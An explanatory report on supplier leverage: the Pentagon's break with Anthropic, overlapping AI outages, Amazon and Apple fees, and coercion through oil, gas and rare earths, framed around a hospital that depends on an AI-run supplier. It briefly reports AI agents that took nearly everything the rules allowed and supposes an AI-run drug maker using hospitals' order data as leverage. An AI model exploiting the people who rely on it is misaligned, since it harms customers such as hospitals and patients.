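It is hard to judge whether the military ended up with better or worse AI. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok faster, but he had led the break with Anthropic. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could equal four hours on government systems. That official mostly blamed the restrictions on GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified AI platform, which did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email.

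Lockheed Martin, which builds fighter jets and missiles, expected "minimal impacts" from losing Claude, saying it was "not dependent on any single LLM vendor for any portion of our work". (Claude is an LLM, or large language model.) The words "any portion" matter because a company that used Claude for engineering and ChatGPT for contracts would have two vendors but no replacement for either. Lockheed had apparently made sure that another model could do each job, so it had already done much of the work of switching. Its statement is a forecast from March, so it doesn't show how smoothly the change went. Michael later called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute, because the leading model changes so often.

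The Pentagon's task was also easier than it might have been. Kahn described its version of Claude as more like a chatbot than an agent acting by itself, and the system had no connection to weapons. An organization whose AI agents place orders, schedule staff and control machines would have more to disconnect and test. The Pentagon also had alternatives, since at least three other companies sold models that could do similar work, while a hospital that wanted to replace its power company probably couldn't find another.

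### Who had leverage, and over what?

The department's leverage came more from its influence over Anthropic's other customers than from its own contract, which was worth at most $100 million a year on average. Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic threatened its sales to every military supplier, including sales unrelated to defence. Anthropic said the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

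The government later told the California court that the designation was much narrower, and that contractors could keep using Claude for other customers and even to write software for military systems, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. After the D.C. Circuit's decision, lawyers at Blank Rome still advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic entirely, as Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports. A cautious contractor has little to gain by testing the ban's limits, so the threat can deter even uses that the law allows.

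Anthropic had leverage over the timing. On the eve of a war with Iran, President Trump told civilian agencies to stop using Claude at once but gave the military six months, because it could not stop immediately. A supplier could have demanded a great deal during those months. Hold-up is most tempting when the customer is leaving, because the supplier has no future sales to protect. Anthropic instead offered to help with the transition. It had a reputation to consider, and Trump had threatened it with civil and criminal consequences if it did not cooperate. It is uncertain whether an AI-run supplier would have been as helpful. The AI agents that Yao and colleagues tested took almost everything the rules allowed, but they did not face the legal and political pressure that Anthropic did.

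Anthropic also had leverage where its product had no equal. In April, while fighting the Pentagon in court, it was discussing its new model, Mythos, with senior White House officials. Mythos was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it. The government seems to have been more willing to give up a supplier of intelligence summaries, which several companies could produce, than a supplier of something it could not easily get elsewhere.

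The Pentagon never obtained Claude without the limits, and Anthropic lost the work. The Pentagon could refuse Anthropic's terms and leave, but it could not make Anthropic deliver what it specified. After leaving, it still faced some supplier conditions, because OpenAI amended its own deal after a public backlash to add protections against domestic surveillance.

A hospital in a similar dispute would have much less power than the Pentagon. It could not forbid other companies to trade with its supplier, and the supplier would not take its threats of prosecution seriously. It would have to rely on being able to switch to another supplier. The Pentagon could also switch, but needed seven months to do so.

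### Outages and shared infrastructure

After the dispute, the Pentagon began using several AI vendors at once. Many organizations do the same so they can keep working when one service fails. This protects them only if the services fail at different times.

On September 3, 2026, three of the best-known AI services failed within two hours of each other. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* gives the times from the companies' status pages. Errors in several Claude models began at about 13:23 UTC and Grok's outage at 13:30. Trouble with ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, began shortly before 15:00. Some people also reported problems with Google's Gemini, but Google did not acknowledge any.

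Nobody had identified a common cause when CircleID reported on the outages that day. Anthropic called its problem an "infrastructure issue" without naming an outside company. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, which rent computers to other firms, and Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, reported no major failures. The timing may have been a coincidence, or people who lost one service may have rushed to the next and overloaded it, though there is no direct evidence of that. Whatever the cause, a customer who subscribed to all three services would still have been disrupted that afternoon.

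Disruptions have become more common, although it is hard to say by how much. The network-testing company Ookla studied 3.72 million problem reports that Americans submitted to Downdetector, a website for reporting outages, between January 1, 2025 and April 16, 2026. It counted a day as a severe disruption if a service received more than ten times its median daily reports for the whole period. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) gives combined totals for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot: 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the fourth, and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for 7, Copilot for 3 and ChatGPT for 2.

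Ookla's method exaggerates the trend for a service that is growing quickly. Claude had almost no reports in early 2025, which pulled down its median. Suppose an app has a median of 40 reports a day, so its threshold is 400. If its users multiply near the end of the period, a small fault that once produced 100 reports might now produce 500 and count as severe. ChatGPT was already popular at the start, so it needed a much larger failure to cross its threshold. It had four of the five days with the most reports, including one with about 68,000. The figures are therefore a poor guide to which service is more reliable. They also measure complaints, and a short outage at a busy hour can produce more complaints than a long one at night.

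Several vendors give less protection than they appear to if they depend on the same things. Suppose a hospital uses two AI services, and each is down for 1 percent of the year, or about 88 hours. If the failures are unrelated, both will be down together for 1 percent of 1 percent of the year, which is about 53 minutes. Now suppose that both run on the same cloud, and that half of each one's downtime comes from failures there:

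time both are down = 0.5% + (0.5% × 0.5%) ≈ 0.5% of the year, or about 44 hours

The second service now helps with only half of the first one's failures. Adding a third on the same cloud would barely help, because the cloud causes almost all of the 44 hours.

Cloud failures can disrupt AI services. Ookla points to two outages that AI users soon noticed, at Amazon Web Services on October 20, 2025 and at Microsoft Azure on October 29. Competitors can also share facilities. Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in Fortune in May 2026 that Anthropic was renting a data center from Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok. If Grok runs at the same site, a power failure there could affect both Claude and Grok, including for a customer who uses one as a backup for the other. The customer might not know beforehand that the two services share a site, since the terms of neither subscription would necessarily disclose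 it.

Vendors in the same country are also subject to the same government. In June 2026, Anthropic shut off access to two models it had just released, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the Trump administration placed export controls on them, as Masnick wrote on the technology site Techdirt. Even if a European hospital bought from three American developers, each with its own data centers, a single US government decision could cut off its access to all three.

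## What has dependence on platforms done to small businesses?

Many small firms reach most of their customers through one platform, such as an online marketplace, an app store or a search engine. The platform's owner can change the fees, rankings and rules, so it rarely needs to cut a firm off. People still run the largest platforms, but software already makes many day-to-day decisions about individual businesses, so these firms have some experience of what dealing with an AI-run supplier might be like.

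Suppose a family makes bedside lamps. It owns its workshop, designs the lamps, hires whom it likes and sets the price at $30. Each lamp costs $14 to make, and the family sells nearly all of them through one marketplace. If the marketplace raises its fee from 35 to 45 percent of each sale, the family's profit on each lamp falls from $5.50 to $2.50. The family still makes every decision about its lamps, but it has lost more than half its income.

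### Why small sellers bargain badly

In a hypothetical case, 1,000 similar shops use the marketplace. Each makes $50,000 a year there and could make $10,000 elsewhere, and each pays the marketplace $20,000 in fees. If one shop leaves, its customers mostly buy from the other 999, so the marketplace might lose only $1,000. It can raise each shop's fees by $5,000 and expect all the shops to stay.

A single company that owned all 1,000 shops could respond to an increase worth $5 million by threatening to leave and take $20 million in fees with it. Leaving would hurt the company too, but the marketplace would have to take the threat seriously. Separate shops can make the same threat only by acting together, but each would do best if the others left and it stayed to serve their customers.

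Some Amazon sellers called a one-day advertising boycott in April 2026 after Amazon announced a 3.5 percent fuel surcharge, a delay in paying sellers until seven days after delivery, and a plan to deduct advertising costs directly from their earnings. The research firm Marketplace Pulse estimates in *The Paradoxical Dependence of Amazon & Its Sellers* that even if 1,000 large sellers had joined, Amazon would have lost about $3 million, less than 2 percent of a typical day's advertising revenue. The day before the boycott, Amazon nevertheless postponed the advertising deductions. Marketplace Pulse thinks Amazon was more worried about a pending antitrust case and the mood of its sellers than about the money.

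The largest sellers may be gaining leverage. Fewer than 8,000 of them now make half of all third-party US sales on Amazon, down from 15,000 less than three years earlier. So few sellers could organize more easily than half a million could, though they might bargain only for themselves.

### Amazon's fees

The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns against corporate concentration, reports in *Amazon's Monopoly Tollbooth in 2023* (2023) that the total Amazon takes from its US sellers rose from 19 percent of their revenue in 2014 to 35 percent in 2020 and 45 percent in the first half of 2023. Fortune (2025) reported higher estimates from Marketplace Pulse, which used accounts from a sample of sellers and found that Amazon's share rose from a third in 2016 to more than half by 2022.

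Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon Takes a 50% Cut of Sellers' Revenue* puts Amazon's basic commission at 15 percent for a typical seller, the same as a decade earlier. Warehousing and delivery take another 20 to 35 percent, and advertising up to 15 percent. Sellers could once treat these services as optional. But a product has usually needed Amazon's delivery service to qualify for Prime, its fast-shipping programme, and advertisements now fill much of the most visible space in the search results.

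Part of Amazon's fees pays for storage, shipping and advertising, which a seller who left would still need, and Marketplace Pulse notes that other warehouses are not always cheaper. The rise in fees therefore overstates how much worse off sellers are. Amazon also points out in its notice to sellers that it did not raise its US commissions or delivery fees in 2025, and that delivery fees would rise by an average of eight cents a unit in 2026.

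Few sellers left when Amazon raised its fees, which suggests that they depend on it. ILSR quotes an internal memo, obtained by a congressional committee, in which an Amazon executive described the loss of sellers after one round of increases as "nothing significant". Leaving gradually is difficult too. ILSR says that if a seller charges less on another site, Amazon may push the product down its search results or remove the button for buying it. This keeps sellers from using another site's lower fees to attract customers there with lower prices.

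### When Amazon sells the same product

Amazon hosts outside sellers and also sells products itself, and it can see which of the sellers' products do well. Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, studied how often it starts selling those products too. In June 2013 they collected data on 163,853 products that only outside sellers offered, from categories such as toys, electronics and sports equipment. By April 2014, Amazon had begun selling 4,852 of them, or 3 percent.

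Amazon tended to choose products that sold well, cost more and had good reviews. It was less likely to choose products whose sellers answered a lot of customers' questions. An investment that is useful with only one partner usually makes a business easier to exploit, as with the hospital's records software. But the effort sellers put into answering questions seems to have given them some protection, perhaps because Amazon would have had to answer the questions itself. Zhu and Liu could not tell whether that was the reason or whether Amazon wanted to keep sellers willing to do the work.

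They matched each product Amazon had started selling with a similar one it had not. Customers gained from Amazon's entry, since shipping was $1.84 cheaper on average, prices were about the same, and the products ranked much higher in sales. The original sellers were 6 percentage points more likely to have stopped offering the product. They also cut the number of products they listed on Amazon by 24.1 percent relative to sellers whose products Amazon had not started selling.

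The data don't include profits, and the study can't prove that Amazon used its sellers' sales figures to pick its targets. A platform's entry also doesn't always hurt sellers. The UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of one product category on the Chinese marketplace JD.com, in which competition from the platform made products more visible and raised their prices. *Friends or foes?*, Zhu's later survey of such studies, also found that the effects on sellers vary. But 3 percent in ten months is enough reason for a small firm to hesitate before building its whole business on one successful product.

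### Apple and the price of leaving

Apple takes 30 percent of most digital purchases made inside iPhone apps, or 15 percent from developers in its small-business programme. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued in 2020 after Apple removed the game from the App Store. Epic lost most of the case, but in 2021 it won an order requiring Apple to let developers send customers to cheaper ways of paying outside the store.

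Apple then allowed the links but charged 27 percent on purchases made through them, or 12 percent for small developers (Tsai, 2026, *Apple Asks Supreme Court to Review Epic Ruling*). It also added warning screens and extra clicks (Park, 2026, *Supreme Court to Hear Apple's Appeal in Epic App Store Case*). On a $10 purchase, a developer charged 27 percent kept $7.30 through a link, compared with $7 inside the app, but had to pay a card processor out of the $7.30. If the processor charged 30 cents, the developer gained nothing by using the link.

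In 2025 a federal judge held Apple in contempt of court. The appeals court later suggested that Apple might charge only what it costs to provide links to external purchases, which would make the fee zero. *Apple Proposes 15% External Purchase Fee* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Apple argued this ignored the value it gives developers, and that in August 2026 it proposed a fee of 15 percent, or 5 percent for small developers. On a $10 purchase, a developer paying the 15 percent fee would keep $8.20, compared with $9.70 if there were no fee.

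The Supreme Court agreed in June to hear Apple's appeal (Constantin, 2026, *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding*). It will hear arguments on January 11, 2027, and developers in the United States pay nothing on these links until it rules (Indie Tooling, 2026, *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers*). Epic's supporters include 32 states, Microsoft and Spotify (Levytam, 2026, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*).

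Apple argues that the 2021 order never mentioned commissions, so charging them could not be contempt. It also argues that Epic sued only for itself, so the order should not cover every other developer. The second argument matters more to small firms, because hardly any small developer could afford to spend six years in court, as Epic has, to win the same right.

### Search rankings and AI summaries

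Websites appear in Google's ordinary search results for free, but they depend on Google for visitors. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for promoting its own price-comparison service and demoting rival services in its search results. The Commission found that after the demotions, traffic to some rivals suddenly dropped by 85 percent in Britain, 80 percent in France and as much as 92 percent in Germany.

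Google now also answers many questions itself with AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries that draw on other people's websites. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) is the best test so far of how the summaries affect those sites. The researchers recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google on desktop computers and recorded their searches for two weeks through a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group, the extension also hid the summaries.

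Summaries appeared for about 42 percent of searches. On these searches, people who saw the summaries clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension hid them. The summaries therefore cut visits to websites from these searches by 38 percent. Agarwal and Sen raised the figure to 39.8 percent in a June revision, PPC Land reports. Clicks on advertisements, which earn Google money, did not change.

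The researchers found no measurable difference in how long visitors stayed or how quickly they left, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality*, although Google has suggested that the lost visits were of little value. People were also no less satisfied with their searches when the summaries were missing.

The total loss is smaller than 38 percent because most searches had no summary. If searches with and without summaries would otherwise send websites the same number of visitors on average, the loss is about a sixth of all ordinary clicks. That is not far from the result of a survey cited in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), in which large publishers' visits from Google fell by a median of 10 percent over eight weeks in mid-2025 compared with a year earlier. *Google's AI Overviews Now Cost Websites 58% of Their Clicks* (2026),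 from the marketing software company Ahrefs, gives a higher figure, but it covers only top-ranked pages and compares different years, between which other things may have changed.

Without an experiment, it is often impossible to tell what caused a loss. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that news sites' visits from search engines held fairly steady until May 2024 and then fell. Google introduced its AI summaries that month and changed its ranking system in August. Either change could be responsible, and a publisher trying to win back readers would need to know which.

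### Decisions that nobody explains

Platforms have too many sellers for employees to judge each one, so they use software to rank products and often to suspend accounts. Jack Nekhala had sold a band for holding bedsheets in place on Amazon since 2014. *Amazon's Monopoly Problem Is Growing* (Knox, 2026) reports that Amazon removed him about two years ago and has never fully explained why. A stranger then offered to get the account back for a fee, and gave details about it that only an Amazon employee could have known. Knox is a campaigner, and one case can't show how common this is. It also isn't clear whether software or a person made the decision. But the stranger was one of several middlemen buying information from Amazon employees. These middlemen would have had little to sell if sellers could easily get an explanation and a fair appeal.

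Advertising prices can be just as hard to understand. In August 2026, 22 states and the FTC, the US agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law, sued Amazon. They allege that Amazon told advertisers the winner of an auction would pay one cent more than the next bid, but secretly added its own minimum price starting in 2019. Suppose a seller bids $2 for a click and the next bid is $1.20. Under the rule Amazon described, the seller pays $1.21. If Amazon's software sets a minimum of $1.90, the seller pays $1.90 instead. If the minimum is $2.50, the seller still wins but pays its full $2 bid.

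The complaint says that advertisers paid their full bid 30 to 40 percent of the time in 2021 and about 80 percent in 2024. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sues Amazon for Deceptive Digital Advertising Sales* (2026) puts the hidden charges at more than $20 billion, and says advertisers could not discover them because Amazon limited the auction data they could see.

Amazon denies deceiving anyone. It says that its bidding page has described bids as maximums since 2018, that advertisers adjust their bids to the results they get, and that the average cost per click, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat from 2019 to 2024. But Amazon also says that winning bids fell by half over the same period. If both figures are right, advertisers ended up paying roughly twice as large a share of what they bid, which fits the FTC's account. A court has yet to decide whether Amazon deceived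 or harmed advertisers.

Amazon's defence also shows how little a seller can learn about its own position. Machine-learning models weigh each advertisement's relevance against its bid, and about 92 percent of the winners in 2024 were not the highest bidders. Amazon says its minimum prices "aren't predictable in advance by anyone, including Amazon or the advertiser", so there may be no employee who can explain why a seller's advertisement has stopped appearing.

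### What sellers gain

Amazon gives a small firm access to customers it could not reach on its own. Listing a product costs little, so a seller can test an idea without renting a shop. Zhu and Liu point out that the seller may also earn its money back before Amazon decides to compete. Outside sellers as a group increased their share of everything sold on Amazon from 60 percent in 2019 to 69 percent in 2025, when total sales were $830 billion, according to Marketplace Pulse estimates cited by Novadata.

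Sellers also behave as though Amazon is worth the cost. In a Marketplace Pulse survey of 181 sellers in early 2026, 24 percent of those most frustrated with fees were reducing Amazon's share of their business, while 42 percent were increasing it (Modern Retail, 2026).

Many sellers probably gain on balance, but the fact that they stay shows only that leaving would be worse. The lamp family would stay for $2.50 a lamp if it could earn only $1 elsewhere. In the same survey, 47 percent of sellers said their profit margins had fallen over the past year. The survey also missed sellers who had already given up. The number of active sellers on Amazon's US site fell from 584,000 in January 2025 to 500,000 in March 2026.

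Sellers do better where the platform has a serious rival. Amazon made what it called some of its largest-ever fee cuts in Europe. *Amazon Cuts Seller Fees In Europe In 'Largest-Ever' Reductions* (Jain, 2026) notes that the new commissions on cheap clothing are similar to those of Shein, a fast-fashion site. This is what one would expect if sellers of cheap clothes could sell elsewhere, though it doesn't prove that Shein caused the cuts.

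### New rules for platforms

The European Union has tried to give small businesses some protections that they lack the power to negotiate themselves. Since 2020, its regulation on fairness to business users has required platforms to give reasons when they suspend a seller, 30 days' notice before they close an account in most cases, and 15 days' notice of new terms. Platforms must also describe the main factors in their rankings. A seller in Nekhala's position would be entitled to an explanation, but the platform could still remove the seller. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation, saying that newer laws cover much of what it does.

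The Digital Markets Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since March 2024, goes further and bans specific practices. Amazon may not use its sellers' private data to compete with them, and it may not stop them from charging less elsewhere. Apple must let developers point customers to cheaper offers, and Google may not rank its own services above similar services from other companies.

The results so far are modest. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting developers' links to outside offers. Apple appealed, and wrote new terms that still charged fees on outside sales. The Commission also told Google in March 2025 that it appeared to be favouring its own services in search, and in November opened an investigation into whether Google was unfairly demoting news publishers. Agarwal and Sen report that Britain's competition authority has suggested letting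 publishers keep their work out of AI summaries. A publisher that opted out would lose little traffic to summaries of its own articles, but Google could still summarize a competitor's.

Enforcement is slow compared with the life of a small business, or with the few weeks Amazon needs to change its fees. The European Commission opened its case on Google's price-comparison service in 2010, fined the company in 2017, and won the final appeal in 2024. The FTC sued Amazon for monopolizing online retail in 2023, and the trial is due to start in late March 2027, although Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports a dispute over whether to postpone it.

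### Losing control without a cutoff

By ILSR's figures, Amazon's share of sellers' revenue grew by about three percentage points a year. A seller asked to give up 45 percent in 2014 might have refused and built up its own website. Few would abandon an established business over a three-point increase, and every year that a seller relies on Amazon's warehouses and advertising, it has less business elsewhere to fall back on. Leaving may never look sensible, even if the seller ends up with terms it would once have rejected.

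A hospital that depends on an AI-run supplier could lose control in the same way. Unlike the lamp family, it is large, can negotiate its contract, and doesn't need the supplier to find it patients. But Amazon's commission stayed at 15 percent while the total bill more than doubled, so a contract that fixed only the basic price would give the hospital little protection. The contract would need to limit the hospital's total bill, including charges for services that are optional now but might not be later. It would also need to set the cost of leaving, or the supplier could charge nearly as much for going elsewhere as for staying, as Apple did.

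The hospital could also decide in advance the total bill at which it will start moving to another supplier. Otherwise its managers will compare each year's terms with last year's, and the increase will usually look too small to justify switching.

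## What have states gained by cutting off energy and minerals?

Governments that control oil, gas or minerals have sometimes stopped deliveries, or threatened to, to change buyers' behavior. The buyers were countries, with more money and more ways to retaliate than an organization such as a hospital has, yet several made concessions within weeks. The suppliers seldom got everything they wanted, and some later lost customers permanently.

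### How trade becomes power

The economist Albert Hirschman explained in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) how ordinary trade can give one country leverage over another. The leverage is greater when the other country gains more from the trade, and when replacing those gains would be slower and more painful.

Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for 1 or 2 percent of Germany's. A break in trade would have wrecked Bulgaria's economy but barely affected Germany's. Germany also paid its neighbours more than the world price for some farm goods, which made it harder for them to sell elsewhere. A drug manufacturer could use a discount to make a hospital dependent in the same way, because a hospital that pays half the market price loses more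 when the arrangement ends than one paying full price.

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended the idea from pairs of countries to networks in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). In many networks, most of the traffic passes through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can shut others out of the network (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what they do on it (the "panopticon effect"). Their examples include SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international payments. The United States searched SWIFT's records for evidence of terrorist financing after 2001, and the European Union made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks in 2012.

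Threatening to use a chokepoint costs the supplier least, because it keeps selling while the buyer decides how to respond. A partial restriction costs the supplier some sales, but it shows that the supplier is willing to act and leaves room to tighten further. A full cutoff hurts the buyer most, but it leaves the supplier with nothing more to withhold and gives the buyer a strong reason to find another source.

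### Oil, gas and a fishing boat

The results of four episodes before 2025 varied widely.

| Episode | What the supplier wanted | Supply lost | What the buyers gave | What the supplier lost later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab oil embargo, 1973–74 | Israeli withdrawal from land occupied in 1967 | About 9% of the oil outside communist countries, at worst | European and Japanese statements favouring withdrawal; American mediation | Much of its market by 1985 |
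| Russia and Ukraine, 2006 | A gas price of $230 per thousand cubic metres, up from $50 | Russian gas for Ukraine, for about three days | A price of $95 | Some trust in Europe |
| Russia and Ukraine, 2009 | Payment of debts and a higher price | All Russian gas through Ukraine, for about two weeks | A ten-year contract with prices tied to oil | Ukraine as a direct customer, from late 2015 |
| China and Japan, 2010 | Release of a fishing captain | Disputed | The captain's release | Part of the Japanese market |

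In 1973 the Arab producers cut output for everyone and also banned sales to the United States, the Netherlands and a few other countries. The ban had little effect of its own, because oil companies supplied the banned countries with non-Arab oil and sent Arab oil elsewhere. The general cut mattered much more. The 9 percent estimate comes from Daniel Yergin's history *The Prize*. The official price of Gulf crude rose from about $3 a barrel before the war to $11.65 in January 1974.

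The Arab producers lifted their oil embargo on the United States in March 1974. By then American diplomats had negotiated an Israeli pullback from the Suez Canal, but Israel kept most of the land it had taken in 1967. The producers had gained a great deal of money but little of what they had demanded. High prices later made it worthwhile to drill in Alaska and the North Sea and to burn less oil. Partly because of this, and partly because of a second price shock after Iran's revolution, output from OPEC, the exporters' group that includes the main Arab producers, roughly halved between 1979 and 1985.

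About 80 percent of Russia's gas exports to Europe crossed Ukraine, so Russia could not cut off Ukraine for long without losing sales further west. During the January 2009 cutoff, homes and factories in Bulgaria and Slovakia ran short of gas. Russia's demand for a higher price was partly commercial, because Ukraine had been paying much less than Western Europe. But the 2009 contract also helped Russia politically, because in 2010 a new Ukrainian government extended Russia's lease on the Sevastopol naval base to 2042 in return for a discount on the gas. Ukraine stopped buying gas directly from Russia in 2015, seven years before Russia cut off most of its gas to the rest of Europe.

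China's reported halt in rare earth shipments to Japan in 2010 looks like the quickest success, but it may not have been an embargo. That September, Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with the Japanese coastguard near disputed islands. About two weeks later, traders reported that the shipments had stopped, and Japan released the captain on September 24. Japanese factories were very unlikely to have run out of rare earths by then, and China was also applying other pressure, including detaining four Japanese citizens.

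China denied that it had ordered a halt. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argued in a 2013 article that Japanese port data showed no consistent drop in imports after the collision. China had also cut its export quotas for all countries in July, two months before the collision. *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (Sanderson, 2026), a paper for the London defence institute RUSI, nevertheless treats the halt as deliberate. It reports that the price of dysprosium oxide, a rare earth, rose from $91 a kilogram in January 2009 to $2,377 in August 2011. The quotas explain such a long rise better than a brief halt in sales to one country does.

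### China's rare earth licences

Rare earths are 17 metals that are hard to separate because their chemistry is so similar. Small amounts go into the magnets in car motors, wind turbines, MRI scanners and guided missiles. In 2024 China mined 60 percent of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91 percent, and made 94 percent of the strongest magnets, according to the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. (The IEA is the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries founded in 1974 in response to the Arab embargo.)

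On April 4, 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven of these metals and the magnets that contain them. KRDO reported that exporters had to apply for each shipment and document how the buyer would use it. In May, China exported 1,239 tonnes of magnets, 74.3 percent less than a year earlier, according to Keen and Georges (2026).

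CLEPA, the association of European car-parts makers, estimated that by early June Chinese officials had approved only about a quarter of the hundreds of applications. CLEPA's *Progress in export license processing* later put the share at 50 to 60 percent. A September survey by the EU Chamber of Commerce in China found that only 19 of 141 applications had been approved (Table.Media's *Survey* (2025)). The chamber had taken up these applications on behalf of its members, so the sample probably included a disproportionate number that had got stuck.

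The shortage stopped factories quickly. Fortune's *How China’s embrace of rare earth export controls* (2025) reports that Ford halted a Chicago plant for a week in May and that Suzuki stopped making certain models. Several production lines and plants closed across Europe, according to CLEPA's *Urgent action needed* (2025). Rare earths make up less than 1 percent of a car's value, but a manufacturer can't sell a car without the motors that contain them.

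### What the United States conceded

In May the two governments agreed to a 90-day truce. The United States cut its new tariffs on Chinese goods from 145 percent to 30 percent, and China cut its own from 125 percent to 10 percent and promised to relax its other measures. China was still slow to issue licences until further talks in June. The United States then lifted curbs on selling chip-design software and ethane to China, and in July it said it would let Nvidia resume sales of an AI chip there. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the chip was part of the agreement on magnets.

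On October 9 China announced much wider controls, covering five more rare earths and the equipment and know-how for processing them. The IEA points out that magnet makers had been turning to one of the five, holmium, to replace the metals restricted in April. Companies outside China would also need a Chinese licence to sell certain goods to each other if Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1 percent of the goods' value. The IEA estimates that full enforcement would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. That is the value of all production that depends on the materials, so it is an upper limit on losses rather than a forecast.

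Most of the October controls never took effect. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of the month, and China suspended the controls for a year. In return, the United States halved a 20 percent tariff it had imposed over fentanyl, and postponed a rule extending its export blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies already on it. China kept the April licence requirements in force.

It is hard to say how much of this China owed to rare earths. Tariffs of 145 percent were also hurting American importers, which gave Trump another reason to lower them. Sanderson thinks China's controls probably influenced the decision. *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, says the controls have repeatedly kept the United States from using its own economic weapons. But the United States gave up only measures it had introduced in 2025,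 and its tariffs on China were still higher than in January. China had mostly used its leverage to limit new American pressure.

The October announcement seems to have achieved about as much as the April restrictions, although China lost almost no sales by making it. The threat was credible because factories had already closed in the spring. China has also maintained the threat by suspending the controls only for short periods. On November 9, 2026, as trade talks continued, it extended the suspension by just two months, to January 10, 2027 (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)).

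### Why a licence can work better than an embargo

Licences let officials treat each buyer and each material differently. In November 2025, Chinese magnet shipments to Europe were 60 percent higher than a year earlier, while American imports fell 11 percent, according to CSIS. The same paper reports that the United States received 17 tonnes of yttrium from China in the eight months after the licences began, down from 333 tonnes in the eight months before. Jet-engine makers, which use yttrium in heat-resistant coatings, had to ration it.

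Licences also let China keep a shortage from becoming a crisis. After European companies complained in May 2025, China seems to have approved the most urgent applications first, according to the European Chamber's *Statement on China’s Export Controls on Rare Earth Elements*. An embargo would have closed many more factories and made it much easier for European governments to agree on retaliation.

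It is hard to prove that a slow licence is coercion. In a survey the chamber published that December, 40 percent of companies said approvals had taken longer than the official 45 days (Porylo, in *China Export Controls Concerning*). A ministry spokesman replied that China approved compliant civilian applications "in a timely manner" (Wang, 2025, in *Ministry*). Officials can also reward exporters they trust. By mid-December China had granted some of them general licences, according to its commerce ministry (MOFCOM, 2025).

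China could restrict exports and still protect its magnet sales. Sanderson reports that it exported more magnets in 2025 than in 2024 because shipments recovered later in the year. But it held back the refined heavy rare earths that foreign magnet makers need, and exports of dysprosium oxide fell to zero in May. The IEA reports that by spring 2026, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, a price gap that gave Chinese magnet makers a large advantage. China also earned more from rare earth ores and metals in the first half of 2026 while exporting less. ANI's *China Rare Earth Export Value Jumps 61.1% in H1 2026* reports that export volume fell 6.4 percent. Revenue per tonne therefore rose about 72 percent, though part of the increase could reflect a change in which metals China sold.

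Not all of this was necessarily coercion. China imports many of its heavy rare earths from Myanmar, where a rebel army had disrupted supplies shortly before April 2025. Sanderson suggests that China may have wanted to keep scarce metals for its own factories.

China also learns from licence applications who uses which materials. Applicants have to name their customers and describe how they will use the material, and CLEPA complained that some had to reveal sensitive intellectual property. German carmakers had to promise with each batch of magnets not to use them for military purposes. Sanderson argues that China is learning things about Western supply chains that many Western companies don't know. In Farrell and Newman's terms, each application adds to the panopticon effect and helps China decide where to use the chokepoint.

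We can infer that an AI-run drug manufacturer could learn just as much by asking hospitals to report their stocks and planned operations with each order. It would then know which hospitals could wait a month for a delivery and which would have to cancel surgery within days. Hospitals would find the request hard to refuse, because a manufacturer would need the same information to share out a scarce drug fairly.

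### Japan and American companies in 2026

In January 2026 China banned exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses for any purpose that could strengthen Japan's military. It was responding to Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks that Japan would help defend Taiwan. In February China barred such exports to 20 Japanese companies and organizations, including the space agency, and put another 20 on a watch list. Civilian buyers could still apply for licences, but their supplies became less reliable.

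In July Japan received 111 tonnes of Chinese magnets, 52.2 percent less than a year earlier, while China's total magnet exports fell only 3.6 percent (News On Japan's *China's Rare-Earth Magnet Exports to Japan Halve in July*). In August the drop was 17.1 percent for magnets and 48 percent for rare earth compounds, according to China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026). Shipments were still down after seven months, which suggests that China had not got what it wanted, perhaps because it is harder for a government to take back a statement about war than to lower a tariff.

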